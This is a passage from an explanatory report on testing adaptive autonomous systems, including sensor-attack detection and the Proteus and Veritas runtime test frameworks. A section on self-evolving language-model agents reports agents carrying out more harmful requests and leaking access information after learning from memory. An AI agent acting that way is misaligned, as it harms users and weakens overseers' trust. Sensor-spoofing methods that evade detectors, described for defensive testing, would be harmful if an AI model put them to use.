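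Sahu and colleagues also tried to separate attacked images from clean ones without training on any attack. Blurred images stood out partly, but images from the other two kinds of attack were mixed in with the clean ones. Two anomaly-detection methods they used for comparison classified about 40% of the test samples correctly. Labelling every sample "clean" would have done just as well, since 40% of them were clean.

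A withheld-attack test would train the detector on two of the classes, test it on the third, and repeat this until each class has been withheld once. Suppose the detector catches 70% of blur, 20% of stripes and 5% of false objects when each is withheld. The team should report all three figures, because an attacker would choose the false objects. The team also has to set the alarm threshold without using the withheld class, since otherwise that class has influenced the detector being tested.

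Even if the detector caught all three classes, we could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 37% of all attack classes, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Even that figure holds only if the three classes are a random sample of future attacks, which they certainly are not.

The withheld class also has to differ in kind from the others. If a detector has trained on weak blur, testing it on strong blur reveals little. The survey *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on sensors by their physical principle. An out-of-range attack uses the quantity the sensor normally measures, but at an unintended strength or frequency, such as light too bright for a camera. A cross-field attack uses a different quantity, such as sound that disturbs a motion sensor. A tester could withhold every cross-field attack and see whether a detector trained only on out-of-range attacks notices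 them.

This classification also includes combinations that physics seems to allow but nobody has yet exploited. For example, attackers have used overly strong signals to distort the output of an amplifier, and Xiao and colleagues expect the same effect in filters and in the circuits that turn a signal into numbers. A laboratory can check its own sensors for such effects before an attacker exploits them. This is about as close as a tester can get to testing an unseen attack, though it covers only the physical effects in the classification.

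As in bad weather, an error in perception doesn't always lead to bad driving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, traced the effects of sensor attacks from 121 papers through the rest of the vehicle's software. It is difficult to make modern lidars detect a false object directly in front of a car, but a moving false object farther away can also cause hard braking if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path. Testing the lidar alone could therefore overstate the danger of one attack and miss the danger of another.

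The same survey identified 12 attack paths that earlier research had overlooked, and testers could use these as withheld cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites attacks that hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but still failed to affect the complete driving system. A withheld-attack test should therefore score what the vehicle does as well as whether the alarm went off.

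### Checking measurements against physics and other sensors

A detector that checks whether measurements are physically possible needs no examples of attacks. Choi, Lee and colleagues proposed such a check for drones and ground rovers in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). It uses control invariants, which are relations between a vehicle's commands and its motion that should hold as long as nobody interferes.

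The delivery robot, for instance, moves at no more than 1.5 metres per second. If its satellite position jumps 40 metres sideways in one second, the measurement must be wrong, whatever the cause. A single comparison with the wheel sensors is enough to catch the error.

A slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose satellite and wheel measurements of speed normally disagree by up to 5 centimetres a second. The detector ignores that much, adds up any excess over time, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 2 metres. If a false signal drifts by 10 centimetres a second, the total grows by 5 centimetres a second, so the alarm comes after 40 seconds. By then the position is wrong by 4 metres, which could put the robot in the road.

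An attacker who knows the allowance can keep the drift at 5 centimetres a second. The total then never grows, but the position is wrong by 1 metre after 20 seconds and by about 40 metres after 13 minutes. Lowering the allowance would cause false alarms on bumpy pavements. It is better to compare the position at least every 20 seconds with something that doesn't drift, such as a kerb the camera can see.

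The largest error that an informed attacker can cause without raising an alarm is a better measure of this kind of detector than its detection rate. To measure that error, the team gives the testers the detector's design and lets them search for the worst undetected drift. Sahu and colleagues instead assumed that attackers knew nothing about their detector. They argue that adapting an attack to it would require very precise patterns of sound or interference, which is plausible but untested. One reason to doubt it is that Carlini and Wagner, in a 2017 paper that Sahu and colleagues cite, bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated images.

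Comparing several sensors makes an attack harder, but by less than it would if attacks on each sensor succeeded independently. If attacks on the camera and the lidar each succeed 10% of the time and are independent, both succeed together only 1% of the time. An attacker who coordinates them can raise this to as much as 10% if both work in the same situations.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies and finds that most researchers attacked one sensor at a time. Few attacked sensor fusion, the step that combines the measurements, and there was a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. In a simulation, Khan and colleagues coordinated false camera and lidar signals to create an object that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that neither sensor fusion nor feedback control fully protects a vehicle.

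An attacker could target 15 different combinations of sensors on a robot with a camera, lidar, radar and satellite receiver (4 single sensors, 6 pairs, 4 groups of three, and all four together), and a team can test every one. If all four sensors give false readings that are consistent with each other, comparing them won't reveal the attack. Safety then depends on limits that don't rely on those sensors, such as a low maximum speed.

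### How many false alarms a fleet can bear

Attack detectors run constantly, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 delivery robots each work ten hours a day and check their measurements ten times a second. They make 36 million checks a day. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports an attack, the fleet has 360 false alarms a day, or between three and four per robot. If there is one real attack a year, it will be among more than 131,000 false alarms.

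To reduce false alarms, the operator could require three suspicious checks in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But a wet lens that causes an error in one check will probably cause errors in the next hundred as well. Testers therefore can't calculate the rate of false alarms from the error rate of a single check, and need to count alarms during long drives in different weather.

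The detector that Sahu and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, so with 95% confidence its false-alarm rate is below about 0.17%. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17% would still mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

To support a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 independent clean checks with no false alarms. The delivery robot makes that many checks in a little over eight hours, but successive camera images are nearly identical, so eight hours on one sunny street provide far fewer independent checks. The team has to collect them over many days and in many places.

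### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Because fuzzing can miss vulnerabilities and detection can miss attacks, testers should also assume that an attack has succeeded. They take control of one component, make it send the most harmful outputs it can, and see how far the damage spreads. This works for unknown attacks because a hijacked camera can send the same false images no matter how the attacker got in.

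Nguyen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on two small research cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the car's software and internal network. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and in runs with projected false lane markings, the attack began after five seconds. They measured how far the steering deviated, how much extra computing the attack caused, and how much it slowed the car's responses.

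The attacks left different traces. Tampering with the steering commands changed the car's direction but added hardly any computing. Flooding the system with data or delaying it slowed the responses but usually changed the steering little. One method of manipulating images both changed the steering and slowed the responses. Such traces could help engineers work out what is happening, although an unknown attack might leave a different one. The cars had no special defences, so the experiments measured the damage from a break-in, not how well a vehicle contains it or recovers.

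To test containment and recovery, the team needs an expected result for each component. For the delivery robot, these might be:

| Component that the tester controls | What must still be true | What recovery should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Charging connection | It cannot send commands to the motors | The robot rejects software that its maker has not signed |
| Satellite receiver | The robot stays on the pavement | The robot uses satellite position again only after other sensors confirm it |
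| Camera | The robot stops for a dummy pedestrian | The robot continues slowly with other sensors, or parks |
| Link to the remote operator | The speed limit applies to every command | The operator regains control through a separate link |

The charging connection is on the list partly because of the Pwn2Own hacking contest. If testers can show that a hijacked charger can't reach the motors, the next flaw found in a charger would inconvenience the operator but not endanger pedestrians.

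Attackers may control more than one component. A system with 12 components has 66 possible pairs, which is a manageable number to test. But it has 4,095 possible sets of any size, so beyond pairs the team should choose sets whose components share a supplier, a password or a network connection, since one flaw could compromise them all.

The response also has to be fast enough. Suppose the robot takes 0.5 seconds to detect false motor commands and another 0.2 seconds to cut off the component that sends them. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels about a metre before it starts to brake. With the braking figures from earlier, it then needs another 0.75 metres to stop on dry ground or 3.75 metres on ice, for a total of 1.8 or 4.8 metres. At 0.8 metres per second, the total on ice is 1.6 metres. The lower speed limit the robot sets for ice also limits the harm from an attack, provided that the hijacked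 component can't change that limit.

A limiter that overrides dangerous commands can help, but the evidence is mixed. Interfuser, another driving system that Sahu and colleagues tested, has a safety controller that restricts its actions. When the attack added false objects, Interfuser's driving score stayed between 35 and 70, while Transfuser's ranged from 1 to 60. But under continuous blur, Interfuser's score fell to 1.5. Even without an attack, it was so cautious that it completed only 74% of the route.

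Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine interference tests, higher than its score without an attack. Interference is unlikely to have improved its driving, so scores probably vary a good deal from run to run. Testers should repeat each attack many times on several routes before attributing a better or worse score to the safety controller.

Stopping can be the wrong response, because an attacker may want the vehicle to stop. If a false alarm makes all 100 delivery robots halt, someone who can trigger the alarm can block 100 pavements and crossings. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) describes a response system that evaluates the cost and impact of possible responses before choosing one. A tester should look for the weakest attack that triggers the most disruptive response.

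Recovery also needs testing. Restarting a hijacked component from a clean copy of its software removes the attacker but leaves the flaw that let the attacker in, so the tester should repeat the attack immediately after the restart. If the attack works again, the robot may get stuck in a cycle of hijacks and restarts. Keeping the component switched off until engineers have fixed the flaw would be safer, if the robot can get home without it.

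### Fog that looks like an attack, and an attack that looks like fog

Freezing fog could set off most of these detectors. Ice on one lens makes the images from overlapping cameras conflict, and when wheels slip, their sensors record movement that doesn't match the satellite position. An attacker may also want an attack to look like bad weather. Nguyen and colleagues list passing for "benign environmental factors" among an attacker's aims, and Zhang and colleagues' classification includes attack-induced errors that are "indistinguishable from benign faults".

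Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a robot can tell an attack from bad weather. Suppose fog blurs the camera in one hour out of 100, and an attacker blurs it in one hour out of a million. Software that attributes every blur to the weather will be right for about 99.99% of the blurred hours and miss every attack. A test should include many examples of each cause and report the errors for each separately.

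Nearby robots can help identify why a camera's picture is unclear, since fog usually affects all of them and an attack may affect only one. But ice can also form on a single lens, and an attacker could target a whole street. The robot should slow down without waiting to learn the cause. The cause matters more for later decisions, such as whether to trust the camera again when the picture clears.

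Teams also need to test weather and attacks together. In fog, the robot may switch from its camera to radar, which leaves an attacker one fewer sensor to fool. An attacker might also imitate fog to cause the switch. In a fog chamber, a team can lower the visibility until the robot switches, place a dummy pedestrian in its path, and replace the radar's output with readings from an empty pavement. The robot passes if it detects that the radar contradicts what little the camera still shows, or if it is moving slowly enough for a touch sensor on its bumper to stop it without hurting anyone.

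## Why tests stop applying when a system adapts

When the delivery robot switches from its camera to radar and lowers its speed limit, many of its makers' tests no longer fit it. Some were written for a robot with a working camera, and others for a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. A test is obsolete if its situation, expected result or difficulty no longer fits the system. An obsolete test may give a false fail, where the system fails the test but meets the requirement behind it, or a false pass, where the system passes the test but violates that requirement.

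There are five main causes of trouble, and the tester has to work out which one is present because the repairs differ.

### Outdated numbers and missing parts

The simplest cause is an out-of-date expected value. Suppose a test requires the robot to cover a 600-metre route within eight minutes. At 1.5 metres per second, the trip takes less than seven. Once the robot has lowered its speed limit to 0.8 metres per second for ice, the trip takes twelve and a half minutes and the test fails every time, even though the company promises delivery within half an hour. The tester can identify this cause by calculating how long the trip should take at the new speed. If the robot takes that long, the expected value is wrong and the robot is fine. If it takes 20 minutes, the lower speed limit doesn't explain the whole delay, and the tester needs to find another cause.

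An outdated number can also produce a false pass. Suppose the makers set the test's stopping limit at 3 metres because the robot's camera recognised pedestrians from 3 metres away. The robot then switches to a radar detector that recognises them from only 2 metres. If it needs 2.5 metres to stop, it still passes the test even though it would hit a pedestrian.

Fredericks and Cheng, in *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give an example from a network of data mirrors (backup servers), the kind of system that Fredericks hardened. If damage reduces the capacity of a server's disk, a test that expects the original capacity will fail even when the damage is tolerable. If the disk breaks down completely, changing the expected capacity will not help, and there is no point in testing it until the disk is replaced.

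Tests also stop applying when the component they test is gone, as with the broken disk, or when the situation they test can no longer arise. The delivery robot can't pass a braking test at 1.5 metres per second while its speed limit is 0.8, because it never reaches the starting speed. But a test of a missing component can still pass. For example, a test that the camera's pedestrian detector raises no false alarms on an empty street will pass if the detector is switched off. The tester can find these cases by checking the log for a component that received no input or starting conditions that never occurred. The tester should record such a test as not applicable but keep it, because it will apply again when, for example, the ice on the lens melts.

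### Configurations without a test

A system can also adapt into a configuration that no test covers. For example, the makers may have tested radar at the normal speed limit and the camera at the lower one, but never radar at the lower one. This is harder to notice because nothing fails, so the tester has to compare the configurations in the robot's logs with the tested ones.

New components cause the same problem. *Towards Change Propagating Test Models In Autonomic and Adaptive Systems* describes a program that updates a system's tests after its components change. The program was highly accurate when components had been removed, but its results for added components were only promising. This is probably because finding the tests that refer to a removed component is fairly mechanical, while testing a new one requires information about what it should do.

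The number of possible configurations can be enormous. In Fredericks and Cheng's simulation, every data mirror has a link to every other, and the software can switch each link on or off. With 15 mirrors there are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 links, which gives 2¹⁰⁵, or about 4 × 10³¹, configurations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion billion years.

Leaving out useless patterns doesn't solve the problem. Only about 0.1% of the patterns split the network into separate pieces. Even if we keep only those that connect all the mirrors with the fewest possible links, which is 14, there are still 15¹³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, and they would take 62 years at the same speed. That count is for 15 mirrors, the smallest network in the experiments. The largest had 30 mirrors and 435 links.

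The network uses very few of these patterns in practice. It reconfigured itself about 20 times in a simulated run of 300 steps. A tester who knew the configurations in advance would need to check only about 20 per run, but nobody can predict them because they depend on which links fail and which messages arrive late. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* similarly describes exhaustive guarantees for adaptive systems as difficult and in many cases impossible.

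### Easy tests and changed surroundings

A test loses much of its value once somebody has tuned the system on it, as with Langford's truck controller. A robot that keeps learning can tune itself to a test in the same way. Suppose it practises every night on a track with one dummy in a yellow coat, and eventually stops for the dummy in 100 runs out of 100. The robot may have become better at recognising pedestrians, or only at recognising yellow coats.

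To find out whether the robot has improved, the tester runs 100 new tests of the same kind with different coats. If the robot stops in only 80 of them, the old test has become too easy. If it stops in all of them, the robot has improved, and the old test is still worth keeping to check that the robot doesn't get worse.

Finally, the surroundings or the attackers may change while the system stays the same. Suppose the robot's software hasn't changed since June, but a hire company has started leaving electric scooters across the pavement. An attacker may also have replaced a false signal that jumps 40 metres with one that drifts slowly. All the old tests still pass, because neither the robot nor the tests have changed. A tester might notice that remote operators intervene more often although the test results are steady, or that recent logs contain conditions outside the tested range. The problem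 is worst for machines that nobody can reach. Song and colleagues mention satellites, which have to cope with hazards for years after launch with nobody there to help.

Testers can't always tell whether the system or its surroundings changed. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) presents a method for testing a network of sensors worn on a patient's body, which checks both the patient and the network for changes. Depending on what it finds, the method can revise the test cases, the way it calculates the expected outcomes, or the strategy for choosing tests.

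### What false fails and false passes cost

False fails mainly waste effort. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and each adaptation makes 5% of them fail wrongly. If the robot adapts 20 times a day, its makers get 200 false fails a day. Investigating them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours.

The engineers will soon want to ignore failures or loosen the limits, but a looser limit that prevents false fails can also allow false passes. If they raise the time allowed for the 600-metre route from 8 minutes to 20, the robot passes at its lower speed. It also passes if its planning software gets stuck and leaves it standing in the road for seven minutes.

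False passes are more dangerous because people rarely investigate a test that has passed. Systems that repair themselves are especially prone to false passes. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (2016) warns that tests of a complete self-healing system are very likely to suffer from error masking, in which one part hides another part's fault. For example, the robot's camera detector might crash and restart every few minutes while the radar takes over. The complete robot would still pass every braking test, but it would no longer be protected against a radar failure. Testing the camera detector separately would reveal the fault.

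For a safety requirement, it makes sense to accept a fair number of false fails to avoid one false pass. It makes sense to accept fewer for a requirement such as punctuality, where a false pass means a late grocery delivery.

### How quickly old results go out of date

Some of the best recent measurements come from software agents, programs in which a language model does tasks with tools such as a web browser. Many agents store experience from earlier tasks and consult it later, so their behaviour can change even if the model does not.

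In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only. They used the same safety tests before and after this to measure how often the agents carried out harmful requests. All seven models did worse on all three sets of tests. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the rate rose from 37% to 50% on one set of web tasks and from 21% to 29% on household tasks in a simulated home. When the agents went on collecting experience during use, their rates rose early and none returned to its original level.

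The stored experience also makes the model's input longer, which might have explained the change, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with additional instructions of the same length. The rate on the web tasks was then 38%, compared with 51% for an agent that had gathered experience during use. They conclude that agents learn from the memories how to finish tasks but not when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

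In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), no model behaved unsafely without memory, but unsafe behaviour appeared once the models had memory. *SEABench* (2026) compares an agent that updates itself with a paired copy that doesn't. In its example, an update that helped with one task leads the agent to disclose unnecessary access information in a later one, while the unchanged copy keeps it private. Testers of other adaptive systems can also keep an unchanged copy. If both copies fail a new test, the adaptation probably didn't cause the failure.

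Memories can also fail in more ordinary ways. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions, with some runs of 200. They recalculated the correct answers from the latest facts at each checkpoint so that the answers did not go out of date.

One of the simpler systems stores the full history and retrieves the passages that seem most relevant. Between sessions 8 and 50, its accuracy with a small GPT model fell by 37 percentage points on facts that had never changed and were still stored. Similar facts had crowded them out of the search results. The agent seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. A test that checks only whether the agent replies sensibly would therefore give a false pass.

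Maintenance, such as replacing the language model, can make a system suddenly lose stored facts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with one in which they kept the original. In the worst case, the replacement increased the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points. Systems that retrieve passages from a stored history lost almost nothing. An operator who upgrades the model therefore needs to repeat the memory tests, even if the new model scores better when it starts with an empty memory.

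Agents can also rewrite their own instructions. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models revise skills, which are documents where experts explain how to do a certain kind of task. The models received no test results or other feedback while rewriting. On a set of 87 tasks, their average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. In a test of medical calculations, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved without a skill.

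About half of the loss on the 87 tasks came with the first rewrite, so it's risky to wait for several changes before testing again. The rewrites mostly removed knowledge that the models would not have supplied themselves. Only 23.1% of those items survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2% of the items that the models consistently wrote on their own. Tests of an expert's unusual instructions would probably reveal the damage sooner than general tests. The experiment didn't include agents that keep a rewrite only if it passes a test, which is a common precaution.

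In most of these studies, the tests still worked and detected the decline. The earlier results were out of date, so the remedy was to rerun the same tests. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore calls for evidence gathered over time instead of one-off measurements.

### Whether the tests have to adapt too

Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that an adaptive system "must be subject to an equally adaptive test". They reason that no test suite can cover every situation a complex system faces, and that a system that learns from a limited suite may acquire biases that suit those particular tests. Testers therefore have to search for cases that the system handles badly and, once it has trained on those, search for harder ones.

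They add that a learning system's abilities may not develop as experienced test designers expect, so tests written entirely in advance could be far too easy for one ability and far too hard for another. They therefore want the tests to develop in parallel with the system from the start and eventually to run alongside it in use.

Gabor and colleagues support this with formal definitions and practical experience, not with an experiment. The argument is convincing for systems that train on their tests, but many adaptive systems don't. Suppose the delivery robot can only choose among three speed limits, choose between two pedestrian detectors, and use or ignore satellite position. It then has 12 configurations, and running 200 one-minute tests in each takes 40 hours. Testing the 132 possible switches between configurations, at a minute each, takes a little over two hours more. The makers can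 run all of these tests before release with a fixed suite.

A network of data mirrors can also be this simple. *RDMSim* (2021), a simulator for such networks, concentrates on two arrangements. One connects all the mirrors as cheaply as possible, and the other includes spare links. The team can test both, but it should check whether the software recalculates the cheapest arrangement whenever prices change or links fail. If it does, "cheapest" could refer to a huge number of different patterns of links.

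A system with a huge number of configurations doesn't always need adaptive tests. A short program can check whether all 15 mirrors are connected in any of the 2¹⁰⁵ patterns. The team has to run it after each reconfiguration but never has to rewrite it. The program is an invariant test, which checks something that must hold in every configuration.

Invariant tests are useful for many kinds of system. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (2018) describes a simulated online marketplace that repairs itself after failures. After each repair, the simulator checks that no components are missing and that every required connection is in place. Fredericks and Cheng treated 7 of their 36 tests as invariant and never let their software alter them. These tests cover requirements such as keeping the data available and staying within the budget.

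Invariant tests still apply when the configuration changes, but they can leave a lot unchecked. The delivery robot would satisfy a rule against hitting pedestrians by never leaving the depot. Invariant tests also don't supply new situations in which to apply the rule. A rule against collisions is still correct after the scooters appear on the pavement, but somebody has to add the scooters to the test track.

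Adaptive tests are risky because they may adjust to a fault. If worn brakes increase the robot's stopping distance from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, a test that simply updates its expected value will accept the worn brakes. Gabor and colleagues recommend precautions that reduce such risks, including keeping old tests that are still valid, making the final tests as independent as possible from those used during development, and allowing the system to change less after release than before it, with human supervision for drastic changes.

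Keeping the old tests is especially important because adaptation can make a system worse. Gabor and colleagues formally define a self-adaptive system as one that never loses an ability as it changes. But the agents that Zhao and Guo tested did lose abilities, and a tester who had replaced every old test with a harder one could have missed the loss.

### What practitioners said about testing

Song and colleagues studied how people in industry approach these problems. They reviewed 45 papers, held an online focus group with eight people in April 2020, and later spoke with five practitioners in four interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. The focus group came from a network of testers in southern Sweden and included several academics. The interviewees worked in the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries.

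The study groups the difficulties of testing autonomous systems under four headings: unpredictable surroundings, complexity, access to data, and missing standards. For example, there is no standard way to repeat tests when engineers revise the system during testing. The study found that conventional methods still took up most of the testing effort, although researchers considered them inadequate for autonomous behaviour.

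One interviewee, who designs automotive systems, said, "We do not expect the testing can be solved with everything known beforehand". The interviewee preferred to start with limited data and an incomplete model, then improve the tests as results came in. This approach resembles Gabor and colleagues' idea of developing tests in parallel with the system, but it doesn't require the tests to adapt automatically.

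The sample is too small, and too dependent on the researchers' contacts, to show how common these views were. The warning that a learning system can respond differently to the same input comes from an earlier paper, not from anything the interviewees had measured. Their disagreement about whether a system with fixed rules counts as autonomous still matters for testing. A team may be able to list and test every configuration of a fixed-rule system before release, but it has to plan to replace tests when a system develops new behaviour.

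## Changing test cases while the system runs

When a team can't list a system's configurations before release, it can let software revise the tests during operation. Fredericks and Cheng built Proteus, a program that decides which tests to run in the current configuration and calls a second program, Veritas, to change the numbers in tests that no longer fit. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* found in 2016 that only Fredericks and his colleagues had considered a test oracle for adaptive behaviour.

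### A feedback loop for tests

*Mitigating Uncertainty at Design Time and Run Time to Address Assurance* (Fredericks, 2015) describes the design behind both programs. A second loop, MAPE-T, runs beside the MAPE-K loop that adapts the system. MAPE-T applies the same four steps to the tests, and the T stands for the testing knowledge that the steps share.

Fredericks gives the example of a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that has driven in random directions for ten seconds and is about to drive in a spiral for 20 seconds. The monitor step detects the change. The analyse step selects the tests that fit, such as one that checks whether the random driving lasted ten seconds, and adds all the safety tests. The plan step checks that the processor has time to spare and schedules the tests. The execute step runs them, compares the results with the vacuum's goals and triggers any changes to the tests.

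Test results also go back to the vacuum's own loop, and a failed test can lead the vacuum to reconfigure itself. A wrong test could therefore make a vacuum that works properly change its behaviour.

The plan step matters most on a machine with one small processor. If the tests run while the vacuum is analysing camera images, both jobs slow down. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* uses a similar loop but runs the full loop only when the monitor detects that the tests need changing.

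### One testing cycle

Before release, an engineer gives Proteus a default suite for each configuration and marks every test as active or not applicable. In the network of data mirrors, for example, a mirror can send updates synchronously, waiting until the receiving mirror has stored them, or asynchronously, in batches. While it sends them asynchronously, tests of the synchronous method are not applicable.

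A testing cycle starts when the network changes its configuration:

1. **Run the default suite.** Proteus runs every active test, including those that passed in the previous configuration.
2. **Score the results.** It calculates how closely each measured value matches the expected one. Fredericks and Cheng call this score relevance, and a test passes if it scores at least 0.75.
3. **Check the requirement.** Proteus compares each result with a utility function for the requirement behind the test.
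4. **Revise the expected values.** If the test and the utility function disagree, Veritas looks for a better expected value.
5. **Switch tests off.** Proteus makes tests inactive if they passed and the utility function agreed. Revised tests and invariant tests stay active.
6. **Repeat.** Proteus runs the remaining tests again until only the invariant ones are left or the network changes its configuration.

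The formula for relevance is:

relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + allowed variance|

The engineer chooses the allowed variance, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 for the readings the engineer expects and prevents division by zero when the expected value is 0.

Suppose a test expects a mirror to have 100 gigabytes of disk space, with an allowed variance of 20, but damage has reduced the space to 60. The relevance is 1 − 40/120 = 0.67, so the test fails. Any reading from 70 to 130 gigabytes would pass.

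Now suppose the mirror has 60 gigabytes of space and has to store 45. Its utility function is 1 minus the space needed divided by the space available, which gives 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. Proteus counts a requirement as violated only when its utility is 0, so the mirror still meets this one. The test failure is therefore a false fail, and Veritas revises the expected value. If the mirror had to store 60 gigabytes, the utility would be 0 and the failure would be correct.

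There are four possible outcomes:

| | Requirement met (utility above 0) | Requirement violated (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Test passes** | Correct pass ("true positive"): switch the test off for now | False pass ("false positive"): reconfigure the system and revise the test |
| **Test fails** | False fail ("false negative"): revise the test | Correct fail ("true negative"): stop testing and reconfigure the system |

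The names in quotation marks come from the Proteus papers, where "positive" means that the test passed. A "false positive" is therefore a missed problem, which many engineers would call a false negative.

Switching off tests once they pass saves time, but an inactive test can't detect a later failure, such as a disk that fails five minutes after its test passed. Fredericks and Cheng expect the network's ordinary monitoring to detect the fault and trigger a reconfiguration, which would reactivate the test. This works only if the fault affects something the network monitors.

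Preparing the default suites is also a problem because the network has far too many configurations to write a suite for each. Engineers could group configurations by the features that matter to the tests, such as whether the mirrors send data synchronously. Fredericks and Cheng leave the automatic creation of default suites to future work.

### How Veritas chooses a new value

Veritas's evolutionary search keeps only two candidates, a parent and a child, because it has to share a processor with the running system. By comparison, Langford's search for difficult driving conditions tried ten candidates in each generation.

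The parent is the current test, and the child is a copy with a randomly altered expected value or range. Veritas runs both, keeps the one with the higher score and makes a new child from it. If the score stops improving, the search can make larger random changes to avoid getting stuck.

In the disk example, the parent has an expected value of 100 gigabytes and scores 0.67. Suppose the first child has an expected value of 80. It scores 1 − 20/100 = 0.80 and replaces the parent. A second child with a value of 95 scores only 0.70, so Veritas discards it. A third with a value of 72 scores 0.87 and becomes the new parent. Proteus stores the revised value in the default suite for that configuration and reuses it next time.

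In the evolutionary search, the score is highest when the expected value equals the latest measurement, rather than the value the disk ought to have. For a single number, a one-line rule could copy the measurement into the test, so it is unclear what the search adds.

To keep Veritas from accepting whatever the system does, an engineer gives each changeable test a safety tolerance, a fixed range that its expected value may not leave. For example, if the vacuum should detect a liquid spill from 0.5 metres away and detecting it from less than 0.3 metres is unsafe, Veritas can't lower the expected distance below 0.3 metres.

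Veritas is also not allowed to change invariant tests, including those for safety and emergency shutdown. One requires the vacuum to switch off all power if it detects liquid inside itself. No configuration change justifies a new expected result for such a test. If an invariant test and its utility function conflict, Proteus alerts an engineer.

### What the experiments measured

Fredericks and Cheng tested both programs on their simulated networks of data mirrors. Each network had 300 time steps to copy between 100 and 200 messages to every mirror, despite random faults in its links, messages and sensors. They compared the programs with a fixed plan that ran the same 36 tests whenever their conditions held and never revised them.

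Over 50 runs, Proteus carried out significantly fewer tests than the fixed plan. It also produced significantly fewer irrelevant tests, false passes and false fails.

These results are counts, though, and Proteus switches off many tests after they pass. If it ran half as many tests, we would expect roughly half as many false results even if none of the tests had improved. A fairer comparison would give false passes and false fails as a share of the tests run. False results also seem to have been rare from the start. The scales on the paper's charts go up to 10,000 tests, but only to 30 false passes, 20 false fails and 4 irrelevant tests.

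Fredericks and Cheng count a test as irrelevant only if its relevance is exactly 0, so the count can leave out tests that no longer make sense. In the disk example, a dead disk with no space would score 0.17, and the score would reach 0 only at a reading of 220 gigabytes.

In his dissertation, Fredericks evaluated the two programs separately on the simulated vacuum, using 72 tests, 17 of them invariant. The vacuum had 120 time steps to collect at least half of the small dirt particles while avoiding pets, spills and steps, and some of its sensors became blocked or failed. Both programs significantly reduced irrelevant tests and false fails, but Proteus had a much larger effect, and only Proteus significantly reduced false passes. Adding Veritas to Proteus did not significantly reduce irrelevant tests further.

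Veritas alone raised the average test score by a statistically significant amount, but the increase may be too small to matter, since the averages with and without it all lay between about 0.32 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the right tests apparently helped far more than revising the numbers in them.

Fredericks also tried loosening the tests' limits in advance, both by hand and automatically. Neither version significantly reduced the number of failures.

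### What testing costs the running system

Fredericks and Cheng found that the simulated network took an average of 23.0 seconds to finish with Proteus and Veritas running, 67% longer than the 13.8 seconds it took with them removed. Most of the extra time went to managing the tests rather than running or revising them. Memory use hardly changed, at 65.3 megabytes with testing and 65.0 without.

A 67% increase could be a serious problem on a robot. If the delivery robot has to finish its control calculations every 100 milliseconds and normally needs 60, the same increase would use up all its spare time, and any further delay could make it brake late.

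Testing might also affect what the system does. The network reconfigured itself an average of 23.0 times with testing and 19.2 times without the framework. This difference was not statistically significant, but a modest effect can easily go undetected in 50 runs with variable results. The delay from testing also changed when the utility functions sampled the network, so they sometimes recorded different states.

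Fredericks later moved the tests into a separate process that ran alongside the network. The program ran about 2.7 times as fast as before, and the remaining slowdown was no longer significant. However, starting a new process for each test made the simulation slower, because starting the processes took more time than running the tests separately saved. A small robot may not have a spare processor core, so its makers would have to measure the slowdown on the robot itself.

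### Later studies

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing*, Fredericks (2018) used the same two simulated systems to compare seven ways of setting the size of Veritas's random changes, with 50 runs of each. All seven gave significantly better test scores than no adaptation, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

Fredericks found this surprising, because these changes are the only way Veritas searches. He attributes the result to the safety tolerances, which leave so little room that almost any search has about the same outcome. This supports replacing the search with a simpler rule, although the study did not test one.

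The study confirms the earlier improvement in test scores, but it isn't an independent replication because it has the same author and uses the same systems. It also didn't involve a physical machine. In his dissertation, Fredericks had left a hardware trial to future work, noting the gap between simulation and reality. A simulated blocked sensor loses range by a programmed amount, whereas a real scratched lens might work well in daylight and badly under a street lamp.

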